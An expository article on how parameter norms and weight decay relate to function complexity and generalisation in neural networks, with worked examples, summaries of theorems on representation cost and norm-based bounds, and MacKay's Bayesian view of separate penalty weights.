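The 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal has Frobenius norm 5 and nuclear norm 7. The matrix with 5 and 0 on its diagonal has the same Frobenius norm but a nuclear norm of 5. Measured by parameter norm, the two are equally complex in a one-layer model, but the second, which uses only one direction of the input, is less complex in a two-layer model.

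Adding layers strengthens the preference for low-rank maps. With L linear layers, the smallest squared parameter norm that can represent a given map, scaled by 1/L instead of 1/2, equals the sum of the map's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L.

| Diagonal of the matrix | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 25 | 7 | 3.73 |
| 5 and 0 | 25 | 5 | 2.24 |

As L grows, the cost comes closer to counting the non-zero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix. Depth in a linear network changes what the norm favours only when there are several outputs. Most regression problems have a single output, so W is a single row of weights β with one singular value, ‖β‖. The cost is then ‖β‖ raised to the power 2/L, which increases with ‖β‖, so the minimum-norm solution is the same at every depth.

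### One input: the total change of slope

For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, the representation cost depends on how much the slope of the curve changes. A unit v·max(0, wx + b) is flat on one side of its kink at x = −b/w and has slope vw on the other, so the slope changes by v|w| at the kink. The unit adds the size of this change, |v||w|, to the path norm. The sum over all units is the total absolute change in slope from left to right, as long as units with the same kink do not cancel. For a smooth curve, this total is the integral of the absolute second derivative.

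Straight lines need a correction. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but a ReLU network needs two units to compute it, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), at a cost of 2. Savarese and colleagues proved that with unpenalised biases the exact cost is

$$R(f)=\max\Big(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\Big)$$

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. For the line x, the first term is 0 and the second is 2. For the example network, both terms are 11.

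The formula shows how a large norm can be a sign of fitted noise. Suppose the true function is flat and the targets lie alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below it, at 11 points spaced 0.1 apart. Joining the points gives slopes of +2 and −2, so the slope changes by 4 at each of the nine interior points and the formula gives 36. With 21 points spaced 0.05 apart, the slope changes by 8 at 19 points, and the formula gives 152. These are the lowest values for any network with unpenalised biases that fits the points exactly, because Savarese and colleagues also proved that joining points with straight lines always attains the minimum. A rapidly oscillating true function also requires a large norm, and a network kept to a small norm will miss it. The norm measures how much the curve bends, and low test error goes with a low norm only if the true function bends little.

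Many different curves can have the same cost. A curve whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 has a cost of 1, and so does a curve whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single kink. Curves that fit the same data can also have equal costs. Joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines takes a kink of size 1 at x = 1 and another of size 1 at x = 2. A flat line up to x = 1.5 followed by a line of slope 2 passes through the same points with one kink of size 2. Both curves have a cost of 2, but at x = 1.5 the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.

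Savarese and colleagues saw this in trained networks. They fitted ten points with a network of 20 hidden units and then with one of 100, using a penalty weight of 0.00001. Both networks reached 4.35, the smallest possible norm for an exact fit, but they computed visibly different functions, and neither function simply joined neighbouring points with straight lines. Two networks can therefore have the same training error and norm but differ in their predictions between the training points, where the test error arises.

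### Penalising the biases

The formula above assumes that the penalty ignores the biases, as is usually advised. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, worked out how the formula changes if the penalty includes the biases of the hidden units. Their network includes an unpenalised straight-line term a₀x + b₀, which removes the need for the correction for slopes at the far ends.

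With a penalised bias, the cheapest version of the unit v·max(0, wx + b) costs |v|√(w² + b²). Its kink is at t = −b/w, so √(w² + b²) = |w|√(1 + t²). The unit therefore costs the size of its kink, |v||w|, times √(1 + t²). For the whole function,

$$R(f)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx$$

When the norm includes the biases, a change of slope adds more to it the further the change is from x = 0. A change at x = 10 adds about ten times as much as an equal change at the origin, so moving all the data along the x-axis can change the shape of the function that fits them with the smallest norm. If the norm leaves out the biases, moving the data doesn't affect the shape.

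Penalising the biases breaks the tie between the two fits in the four-point example. The fit that joins the points has unit kinks at 1 and 2 and a penalty of √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65. The fit with a single kink of size 2 at 1.5 has a penalty of 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61. The single kink has the smaller penalty because √(1 + x²) is convex, so two kinks of the same sign are penalised more than one kink of their combined size at the average position. The difference is only about 1% here. If the data are centred, so that the points lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the penalties are 2.24 and 2, a difference of about 12%. Far from the origin, √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line, so merging kinks barely reduces the penalty. The effect of penalising the biases therefore depends on how the inputs are centred and scaled.

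Boursier and Flammarion turned this into two theorems about curves that pass exactly through n data points. They move from point to point and track only the slope at each one, because a single kink between neighbouring points is enough and the slopes at those two points determine its position and size. Their first theorem is that exactly one function has the lowest cost. That function has at most n − 1 kinks. Without the bias penalty, some lowest-cost interpolators have infinitely many.

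The second theorem states that this unique minimum-norm function also has the fewest kinks of any function that fits the data, provided the data meet a condition. When the points are joined with straight lines, the resulting line must not bend the same way, upwards or downwards, throughout any stretch of six or more consecutive points. Three points on a common straight line interrupt such a stretch. The condition can hold when the true function consists of a few straight pieces and may fail when it is a quadratic. The paper gives a six-point example in which the minimum-norm function does not have the fewest kinks. For random data with an upward-bending stretch of 35 points, the minimum-norm function rarely had the fewest kinks. Its number of kinks seemed able to approach 34, whereas the fewest possible was 17.

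To check the prediction in training, they fitted a small one-dimensional data set with a network of 200 hidden units and a penalty weight of 0.001, once with the biases in the penalty and once without. The starting weights were random, and the network had no free straight-line term.

| | Biases in the penalty | Biases not in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kinks in the fitted curve | 2, the fewest that fit the data | scattered over many positions |
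| Shape near x = −0.5 | a sharp corner | almost smooth |
| Shape near x = 0 | no kink | an additional clear kink |

In the penalised run, all 200 units remained but produced only two kinks between them, so a much narrower network could compute the same function. When the free straight-line term was added, the penalised run again gave two kinks, and the other curve became even smoother. With small starting weights, both versions gave sparse curves. The authors attribute this to gradient descent, which updates biases and weights in the same way and so keeps the biases small without any penalty.

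Boursier and Flammarion compared the shapes of the curves, not their test errors. They write that the benefit of sparsity for generalisation "remains unclear", because the known guarantees on test error usually depend on the norm and not on the number of units. But they say in their conclusion that they believe sparsity is one reason neural networks generalise well. Their theorems do not settle the question. The two-kink curve should do better if the true function has two corners, but a curve with many small kinks may be closer if the function is smooth. Their result qualifies the textbook advice to leave biases out of the penalty, because the biases in a hidden layer help determine where the curve can bend.

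### Several inputs and more layers

With several inputs, each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) describe the smallest parameter norm that can represent a function using its Radon transform, which gives the function's integral over each such surface. With d inputs, this norm is roughly the total size of the (d + 1)-th derivative of the Radon transform as each surface moves along its perpendicular direction. With one input, this is again the total size of the second derivative. The exact result requires that the norm leave out the biases and that the network include an unpenalised linear term.

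The number of inputs affects which functions a network can represent with a small parameter norm. If a function of d inputs has derivatives up to order d + 1 that all have finite total size, the norm needed to represent it is finite, so the smoothness required for this guarantee rises with the number of inputs. A smooth bump of fixed height and radius ε requires a norm of about 1/ε. With one input, a triangular tent of height 1 and half-width ε requires a norm of 4/ε, because its slope changes by 1/ε, 2/ε and 1/ε. With two or more inputs, a piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region generally requires an infinite norm. A shallow network can approximate it arbitrarily closely, but its weights must grow without limit as the error shrinks.

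Savarese and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler formula for functions of several inputs, based on the function's average curvature over a large ball. They built a bump-shaped function whose average curvature tends to zero as the ball grows, even though the network that computes it has a positive norm. Sums of such bumps can fit any finite data set, so the simpler formula would have assigned a value of zero to a network that fits noise exactly.

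Depth also changes the norm a function requires. Ongie and colleagues found a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a small norm, but that no network with one hidden layer and a bounded norm can compute. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, added linear layers to a ReLU network, which changes the norms its functions require but not the set of functions it can compute. When a simple function of a few input directions fits the data, the minimum-norm fit in the deeper network is constant in all directions perpendicular to them. Depth may matter less with one input. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points and again recovered fits that require the minimum norm in a one-hidden-layer network, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

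*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) proves that the representation cost does not come from a norm on functions when a network has more than two layers of weights and at least two inputs and two outputs. A norm must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. Linear networks with four layers violate it. For these networks, the square of the sum of the square roots of the singular values doubles when the function doubles, as a norm should. By this measure, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which act in different directions, each have size 1, but their sum has size 4, while the triangle inequality allows at most 2.

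The squared norm therefore measures a function only relative to an architecture. If two networks differ in depth, their norms may differ because of the depth and not because of the functions they compute.

### Program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates the smallest norm to a very general measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. Musat proved that, for a particular class of networks, the smallest squared norm satisfies

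$$\frac{\min\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where δ is the spacing between allowed weight values and the sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. A function whose shortest program has about a million bits would need roughly 50,000 weights of size δ.

The proof is a counting argument in two directions. Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so the squared norm divided by δ² is at least the number N of non-zero weights. A program can describe the network by listing the position of each non-zero weight, which takes about log₂N bits, and its value, which takes a few more. The shortest program is therefore not much longer than N log₂N bits. In the other direction, Musat builds a network that stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a weight matrix, then reads and runs it. Each non-zero weight stores about as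 many bits as it takes to specify its position, so the two bounds agree.

The argument depends on several assumptions about the network. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has a memory that grows with each step, so that it can run any program. Its weights are multiples of δ up to a fixed maximum, and its inputs and outputs are strings of symbols. Small regression networks have real-valued outputs, no loop, weights that can be almost arbitrarily small, and functions that short programs can describe. Their norm behaves differently from program length. Doubling a regression function doubles its total change of slope, and so its norm penalty, but lengthens the program for it by only a few bits. Musat's norm counts weights because the fixed spacing prevents them from shrinking. Musat points to a closely related result by Jacot for real-valued functions, which bounds the smallest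 norm of a residual network above and below in terms of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the function.

The theorem also does not establish that training finds the network of smallest norm. The global minimum of the penalised objective compresses the data nearly as well as the best program only if the penalty weight is matched to the complexity of the task. Drawing weights at random does not favour short programs either. As the network grows, independent random weights either almost never have a small norm or almost always give a network that produces no output. Musat aims to explain why networks with smaller norms generalise better, but the linear examples showed that they do so only under some conditions. The theorem gives a reason why a small norm can mean a simple function, but it does not show that this function is the correct one.

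### Penalising the function directly

If the norm of the weights is only an indirect measure of the function, one could penalise the function itself. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, made this case before most of the results on representation cost. They observed that rescaling layers or swapping units changes the weights but not the function, so the norm of the weights is not a norm of the function. They proposed penalising the average squared output over inputs z drawn from some distribution,

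$$\|f\|^2=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,f(z)^2\,\big]$$

Computing such a norm exactly is hard. For any logical formula of a standard type, they constructed a ReLU network of depth 4 whose output is non-zero somewhere exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Every norm is zero only for the zero function, so a fast method for computing any norm of such networks would also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. They concluded that one should not expect a simple penalty on the weights to capture the complexity of the function.

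Later results on representation cost partly answer this objection. For networks with one hidden layer, the penalty corresponds to a definite property of the function once training has reached a global minimum. Instead of computing the norm, one then has to find that minimum, which can also be hard.

Rannen Triki and colleagues avoided the exact calculation by averaging the squared output over a fresh sample of inputs at each training step. On MNIST, they trained on ten random subsets of 100 images each and tested on 10,000. Adding the function penalty to weight decay gave lower test error than adding dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Training diverged with some of the random distributions they tried for the sampled inputs. A network trained to label every pixel in street scenes scored 60.8% with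 the full training set and 47.2% with 500 images, and the function penalty raised the second score. All of these are classification tasks, in which smaller outputs mean less confident predictions.

In regression the penalty has a different meaning. A constant prediction of 5 has an average squared output of 25, but its representation cost is zero if the output bias is not penalised. A rapidly oscillating function that stays within 0.1 of zero has an average squared output of at most 0.01, but its representation cost can be very large. Rannen Triki and colleagues penalise the function's height, whereas weight decay with unpenalised biases penalises its bending. Cheng and colleagues use height, computed from a classifier's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, as one of their complexity measures.

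## What do norm-based generalisation bounds guarantee?

A small norm limits which functions a network can compute, for example how much a curve can bend. A generalisation bound turns such a limit into a statement about new data:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+C$$

The inequality holds with high probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training examples. The term C depends on the size of the weights and the number of examples, and can be computed without held-out data. Most proofs find a C that works at the same time for every network in a class, such as all networks whose layer norms stay below given limits. This approach, called uniform convergence, covers any network in the class that training might produce, but C must be large enough for the worst one.

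### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a class of functions is. Replace the n training targets with coin flips ε_i, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with them. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all coin flips:

$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\;\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i f(x_i)$$

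A class with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function agrees with random signs no better than chance. A class that can output every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity at least 1. The class of ReLU networks with no limit on the weights has infinite complexity, because doubling the output weights doubles the agreement with the random signs.

For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M and inputs of length at most B, the w that agrees most with the random signs ε_i points along the sum of the ε_i x_i, and its agreement is M/n times the length of that sum. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero over the signs, so the expected squared length is the sum of the ‖x_i‖², which is at most nB². The complexity is therefore at most MB/√n, regardless of the number of features.

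The step from complexity to test error is standard. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, state it for classification. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+2R_n(\text{losses})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R_n(losses) is the complexity of the class of functions that map each example to its loss.

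### From one layer to many

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) extends the linear argument to L layers of weights. Suppose layer j has Frobenius norm at most M_j. Maximising over the last layer's weights gives a factor of M_L, as in the linear case, and removing the ReLUs beneath it contributes another factor of 2. Repeating this for every layer gives a complexity of order B·2^L·M_1⋯M_L/√n.

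Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, replaced 2^L with √L. They peel off the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, so the factors of 2 add up to L·ln 2 instead of multiplying. Choosing the scale of the exponential well reduces this to a square root:

$$R_n\le\frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1\big)\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L}{\sqrt n}$$

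They argued that depth alone should not matter, because a long chain of single ReLU units computes the same functions as one unit. A second version of their bound has no explicit depth factor, but it shrinks only as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a 1/√n bound. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) keeps the 1/√n rate and removes the depth factor in most cases. Its bound uses the ratio of each layer's spectral norm to its Frobenius norm. If the ratio is at most one half in every layer, the depth term stays below a constant however many layers there are. The term grows with depth only if nearly all the early layers are close to rank one.

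The bound of Bartlett and colleagues multiplies the layers' spectral norms, which are never larger than their Frobenius norms, but also includes a correction for how each layer's weights are spread across its rows.

| Bound | Norms | Depth factor | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* | Frobenius product | 2^L | none | 1/√n |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral product with a row correction | at least L^1.5 | logarithmic | 1/√n |
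| Golowich and colleagues, first version | Frobenius product | √L | none | 1/√n |
| Golowich and colleagues, second version | Frobenius product | none | none | 1/n^0.25 |
| Sellke | Frobenius product and spectral ratios | usually none | none | 1/√n |

The product of the layer norms can itself depend strongly on depth. If each of ten layers has Frobenius norm 2, the product is 1,024. Golowich and colleagues also proved that some product of layer norms is generally unavoidable in these bounds, and that limiting only the spectral norms can't give a bound that is independent of width.

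Weight decay controls these products indirectly, by penalising the squared parameter norm ‖θ‖². By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of the Frobenius norms of L layers is at most (‖θ‖²/L)^(L/2), which equals ‖θ‖²/2 for two layers.

### One bound, worked out

The standard step does not apply directly to squared loss, because neither the loss nor its slope has an upper limit. The slope determines how much a change in the prediction can change the loss. The usual remedy is to assume bounded targets and clip the network's outputs to the same range.

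Take the small network with hidden weights 3 and 4 and output weights 1 and 2, which computes 11x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 200 examples with inputs between −1 and 1, and that the targets are exactly the network's own outputs, with no noise. Targets and clipped outputs lie between 0 and 11, so the squared loss is at most 121 and its slope at most 22. The slope multiplies the complexity. The last term in the standard step assumes a loss of at most 1, so it has to be multiplied by 121. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05, the first bound of Golowich and colleagues gives:

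| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 5 × √5 | 11.2 |
| Factor for two layers | √(2 × 2 × ln 2) + 1 | 2.67 |
| Complexity | 2.67 × 11.2 / √200 | 2.11 |
| Contribution to the loss | 2 × 22 × 2.11 | 92.7 |
| Sampling term | 121 × 3 × √(ln 20 / 400) | 31.4 |
| Bound on the gap | 92.7 + 31.4 | 124 |

The network's training and test errors are both zero, but the bound on its test error is 124, which is more than the largest possible error of 121. This calculation slightly understates the bound, because it treats the norm limits as fixed before training. Setting them from the trained network adds another term.

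Part of the looseness comes from the inequalities in the proof. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a direct calculation gives this class a complexity of about 0.36 instead of 2.11, which lowers the bound on the gap to about 47. That is still poor, since always predicting the average target, 2.75, gives a test error of 12.6. The original bound would fall to 12.6 only with about 19,000 examples. A sharper dependence on depth doesn't help here. Sellke's formula has a leading constant of 15, and the first layer of this network has rank one, so his complexity bound is about 16.8.

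### Guarantees for penalised regression

Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks*, avoid bounded losses by studying penalised least squares itself. They write a network as κg, where g has parameters of size at most 1 under some chosen measure of size and κ ≥ 0 is a scale, and they penalise only the scale:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\kappa\,g(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\kappa$$

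Let the targets be y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i, where ε_i is now the noise in the targets. The key quantity is the "effective noise" z, the largest value of |(2/n)Σ ε_i g(x_i)| over all networks g of size at most 1. It resembles Rademacher complexity, with this noise in place of coin flips.

The proof is short. Let κ̂ĝ be the minimiser and κg any other network. Comparing their objectives and cancelling the noise terms they share gives

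$$\mathrm{err}^2(\hat\kappa\hat g)\le \mathrm{err}^2(\kappa g)+\hat\kappa z+\kappa z+\lambda\kappa-\lambda\hat\kappa$$

where err² is the mean squared distance from f* on the training inputs. If λ ≥ z, the terms in κ̂ sum to at most zero, and the error is at most err²(κg) + 2λκ. The penalised network therefore does nearly as well as any network that is both close to f* and small in scale.

The theorem covers many measures of size, but Taheri and colleagues worked out the required λ only for the sum of absolute weights. In that case λ shrinks roughly as 1/√n and grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Their example network has ten hidden layers and 27,550 parameters, and ten times as many parameters would raise λ by only about 10%. In their formula, λ also falls steeply with depth, partly because of how the network is scaled. All the layers share a total size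 of 1, so representing the same function with more layers generally takes a larger κ.

With one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, dividing all the weights by √κ divides the output by κ. If size is measured by the parameter norm, κ is the squared parameter norm, and the objective is ordinary weight decay with one penalty weight for both layers. The theorem therefore applies to the small example. Suppose the true function is again 11x for positive x, the noise has variance 1, and the 200 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effective noise stays below 0.065 with 95% probability. The smallest squared parameter norm that represents the function is 22, so with λ = 0.065 the error on the training inputs is at most 2 × 0.065 × 22, or about 2.9. This bound is somewhat informative, since predicting zero everywhere has an error of 20, but it is far above the expected error of about 0.01 from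 least squares on the two slopes, one on each side of zero. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the global minimum.

In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) study how fast the error falls with more data when the target function is sparse and compositional, meaning it is built from pieces that each take only a few inputs, such as g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)). They minimise the squared loss over sufficiently wide networks whose product of Frobenius norms, adjusted for biases, is at most K. Target values are bounded, and four extra ReLU units clip the output. By the result of Golowich and colleagues, the complexity scales as K/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A larger K therefore raises the complexity but lets the network approximate the target function better, and the best K balances these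 two effects.

For a function of two inputs that is only assumed to have a bounded slope, the best K grows as n^(3/8) and the guaranteed excess error shrinks as n^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. The classical rate for this problem is n^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes four times as much data.

The compositional structure helps when there are many inputs, because the exponent depends only on the size of the pieces and the number of levels. For a binary tree of two-input pieces, the exponent is 1/26 for 16 inputs and 1/44 for 128. The classical exponents for unstructured functions with the same limit on slope are 1/9 and 1/65, so the norm-based guarantee is better than the classical one only when there are many inputs. Huang and colleagues say that neither half of their argument is known to be sharp.

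### Norms that grow with the data

Norm-based bounds can be loose at a given sample size, and they can also grow with more data while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained a fully connected network of width 1,024 on MNIST with one example per gradient step, always stopping when it classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With m training examples, the test error fell as m^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds divide by only √m, so they grew as m^0.68. Four times as much data cut the test error by nearly half and multiplied the bounds by about 2.6.

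The size of the effect depends on the setting. With a batch size of 32, the bounds did fall, as m^(−0.23), but the test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost flat. Under squared loss, with the digit labels as numerical targets, the distance from the starting weights still grew as m^0.35. The parameter norm, or distance from zero, grew as m^0.42 in a network of width 256 once m exceeded about 8,000.

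A norm can grow without making generalisation worse. In ridge regression with a tuned penalty, the norm grows as the error falls, and in the analysis of Huang and colleagues the best K grows with n. But the bound does not shrink with n if the norm in its numerator grows as fast as √n or faster.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no better choice of norm would make these bounds useful. One case is a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label and very many coordinates of pure noise. One gradient step from zero adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a training example, y times the output is about 4 from the signal plus 32 from that example's noise, which the weights have stored. On a new example the stored noise contributes almost nothing, so the signal determines the prediction and the test error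 is tiny.

Flipping the noise coordinates of every training example gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original, but the classifier now scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on each point and misclassifies them all. A uniform bound must hold for this classifier on nearly all datasets, including flipped ones, so C must be close to 1, the largest possible error. The weight norm grows as √m, which cancels the 1/√m in the linear bound. They constructed a similar bad dataset for a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units.

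The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the generalisation gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter also state that the proof does not rule out uniform convergence for gradient descent with weight decay, which matters for penalised regression because the penalty suppresses some of the stored noise.

### A limit on tightness

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on any formula computed from the training data and the trained network alone. The result concerns classification with a class of functions that can label some set of d inputs in every possible way (the largest such d is the class's VC dimension). The training set includes labels for at most half of these inputs.

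Suppose training returns a function h that fits all the training examples. Its test error is 0 if h is the true labelling, but at least 1/4 if the unseen labels are random and h gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong. The data and h are the same in both cases, so any formula computed from them gives the same estimate and must be off by at least 1/8 in one case. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for a large share of combinations of algorithm and data distribution. Giving the formula a full description of the training algorithm helps only partly, because if the algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no formula can estimate its error closely for every distribution.

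Their theorems cover classification error, not squared loss. They count bounds based on Frobenius and path norms among those affected, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They suggest either stating for which data distributions a bound should be tight or making explicit assumptions about the algorithm. The guarantee of Taheri and colleagues fits the first suggestion, since it is small only if a network of small scale comes close to the true function. Confirming that assumption from the data requires a further test, such as one on held-out examples.

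### Loose bounds as rankings

A norm-based bound that is far too large may still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. Two networks trained on the same data share the sample size and most of the constants, so their bounds differ mainly because their norms differ. Bartlett and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained AlexNet, an image-classification network, on CIFAR-10 with the original labels and with random ones. During training, the product of spectral norms closely followed the test error minus the training error, while the plain norm of the weights did not. The product was also larger for random labels.

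No theorem guarantees such an ordering, however. If the upper limit on error is 124 for one network and 47 for another, the first network can still have the lower error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that bounds for modern networks are best read as measures for comparing models, but show that the comparison changes easily. They trained ResNet-50, a large image network, on pictures of clothing. With the smallest training sets, replacing gradient descent with momentum by Adam at the same learning rate lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back to 100,000 or more. Whether a norm ranks networks correctly therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer can depend on how the networks were trained.

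## Why would different groups of weights need different penalties?

Weight decay with a single penalty coefficient adds the squares of the hidden weights to those of the output weights as if both had the same unit, but in regression they do not. MacKay (1992) argued in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models*, that changing the units of the inputs or the targets rescales the two layers independently. A shared penalty can therefore give different answers to the same problem expressed in different units.

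### Changing the units of a regression problem

Take the earlier one-hidden-layer network with a sigmoid φ, an S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j}v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c$$

If the inputs are expressed in a smaller unit, so that every input number becomes a times as large, dividing all the hidden weights by a keeps each w_j·x, and therefore every prediction, the same. If the target numbers become g times as large, multiplying the output weights and c by g gives the same predictions in the new unit. Rescaling the inputs therefore changes only the hidden layer, while rescaling the targets changes only the output layer.

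The rescaled network is the old network in new units, so a consistent penalty should select it whenever it selected the old one. Write λ_W and λ_v for the penalty weights on the hidden and output weights, and λ′_W and λ′_v for their values in the new units. The objective for the rescaled network is

$$g^2\times(\text{training error})+\lambda'_W\,\frac{\|W\|^2}{a^2}+\lambda'_v\,g^2\|v\|^2$$

This is g² times the old objective, and therefore has its minimum at the same function, if

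$$\lambda'_W=a^2g^2\,\lambda_W,\qquad \lambda'_v=\lambda_v$$

Two penalty weights that were equal before the change stay equal only if ag = 1. For example, switching the inputs from metres to centimetres makes a = 100, so the hidden weights need a penalty weight 10,000 times as large to keep the same fit. If both layers keep the old shared value, the hidden weights are barely penalised, and the network can fit much sharper bends than it could in metres.

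Shifting the inputs can also increase the penalty on the hidden biases without changing the function the network computes. Converting Celsius to kelvin adds 273 to every input, so a unit with weight 0.1 and bias 0 needs a bias of −27.3 to compute the same output. Its squared bias rises from 0 to about 745, while its squared weight stays at 0.01. This is a reason to leave the biases out of the penalty or give them their own penalty coefficient.

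The argument is weaker for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes the same function if its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weight is divided by that constant, so the smallest value of λ_W‖w‖² + λ_v v² at a fixed function is 2√(λ_Wλ_v)·|v|‖w‖. If the biases carry no penalty, only the product of the two penalty weights affects which function is best, and multiplying one shared penalty by ag can compensate for the change of units. A sigmoid unit can't be rescaled this way, because the size of its incoming weights determines how curved its response is. Even in a ReLU network, one penalty on all the hidden weights is inconsistent if the inputs' units change by different factors, for example if one input goes from metres to centimetres while another stays in kilograms.

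Standardising the inputs and targets, so that each has variance 1, removes the dependence on units, but equal penalties may still be wrong for the standardised problem. *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* instead describes a prior distribution that does not change when the variables are shifted or rescaled. This prior does not shrink the weights as weight decay does, so the user needs some other way to choose the size of the network.

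### The penalty as a prior

The consistency argument says that the penalties must be free to differ, but not what their values should be. MacKay's answer treats training as statistical inference. Before seeing any data, suppose that each weight in block b comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α_b. This is the prior. Suppose also that each target equals the network's output plus normal noise of variance σ². Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the data. The negative logarithm of the posterior, leaving out constants, is

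$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac12\sum_b\alpha_b\|\theta_b\|^2$$

As Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, explains, minimising this expression is ordinary training with weight decay. Multiplying it by 2σ²/n gives the penalised training error, with penalty weights

$$\lambda_b=\frac{\sigma^2\alpha_b}{n}$$

The penalty coefficient for a block of weights is therefore the noise variance divided by the product of n and the expected squared size of a weight in that block. Krogh and Hertz's rule for linear networks has the same form. Setting λ_W = λ_v means assuming that hidden and output weights are typically the same size, and there is no reason to expect this when they are measured in different units.

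### The evidence

The prior variances are themselves unknown. Choosing them to fit the training data best would fail, because the best fit always comes from no penalty at all. MacKay instead chose the values that make the data most probable once the weights have been averaged out over the prior. This probability is the evidence, or marginal likelihood:

$$P(D\mid\alpha,\sigma)=\int P(D\mid\theta,\sigma)\,P(\theta\mid\alpha)\,d\theta$$

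Bishop explains that the evidence limits complexity because probabilities must sum to one. A flexible model can produce many different data sets, so it has to give each of them a small probability. A rigid model gives high probability to only a few, which may not include the observed one. The evidence is highest for a model that is just flexible enough to fit the observed data.

For a neural network the integral has no exact formula. MacKay approximated the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, a step known as the Laplace approximation. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, gives the resulting formula, which with separate blocks reads

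$$\ln P(D)\approx-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2-\frac12\sum_b\alpha_b\|\theta_b\|^2-\frac12\ln\det A+\frac12\sum_b k_b\ln\alpha_b-\frac N2\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

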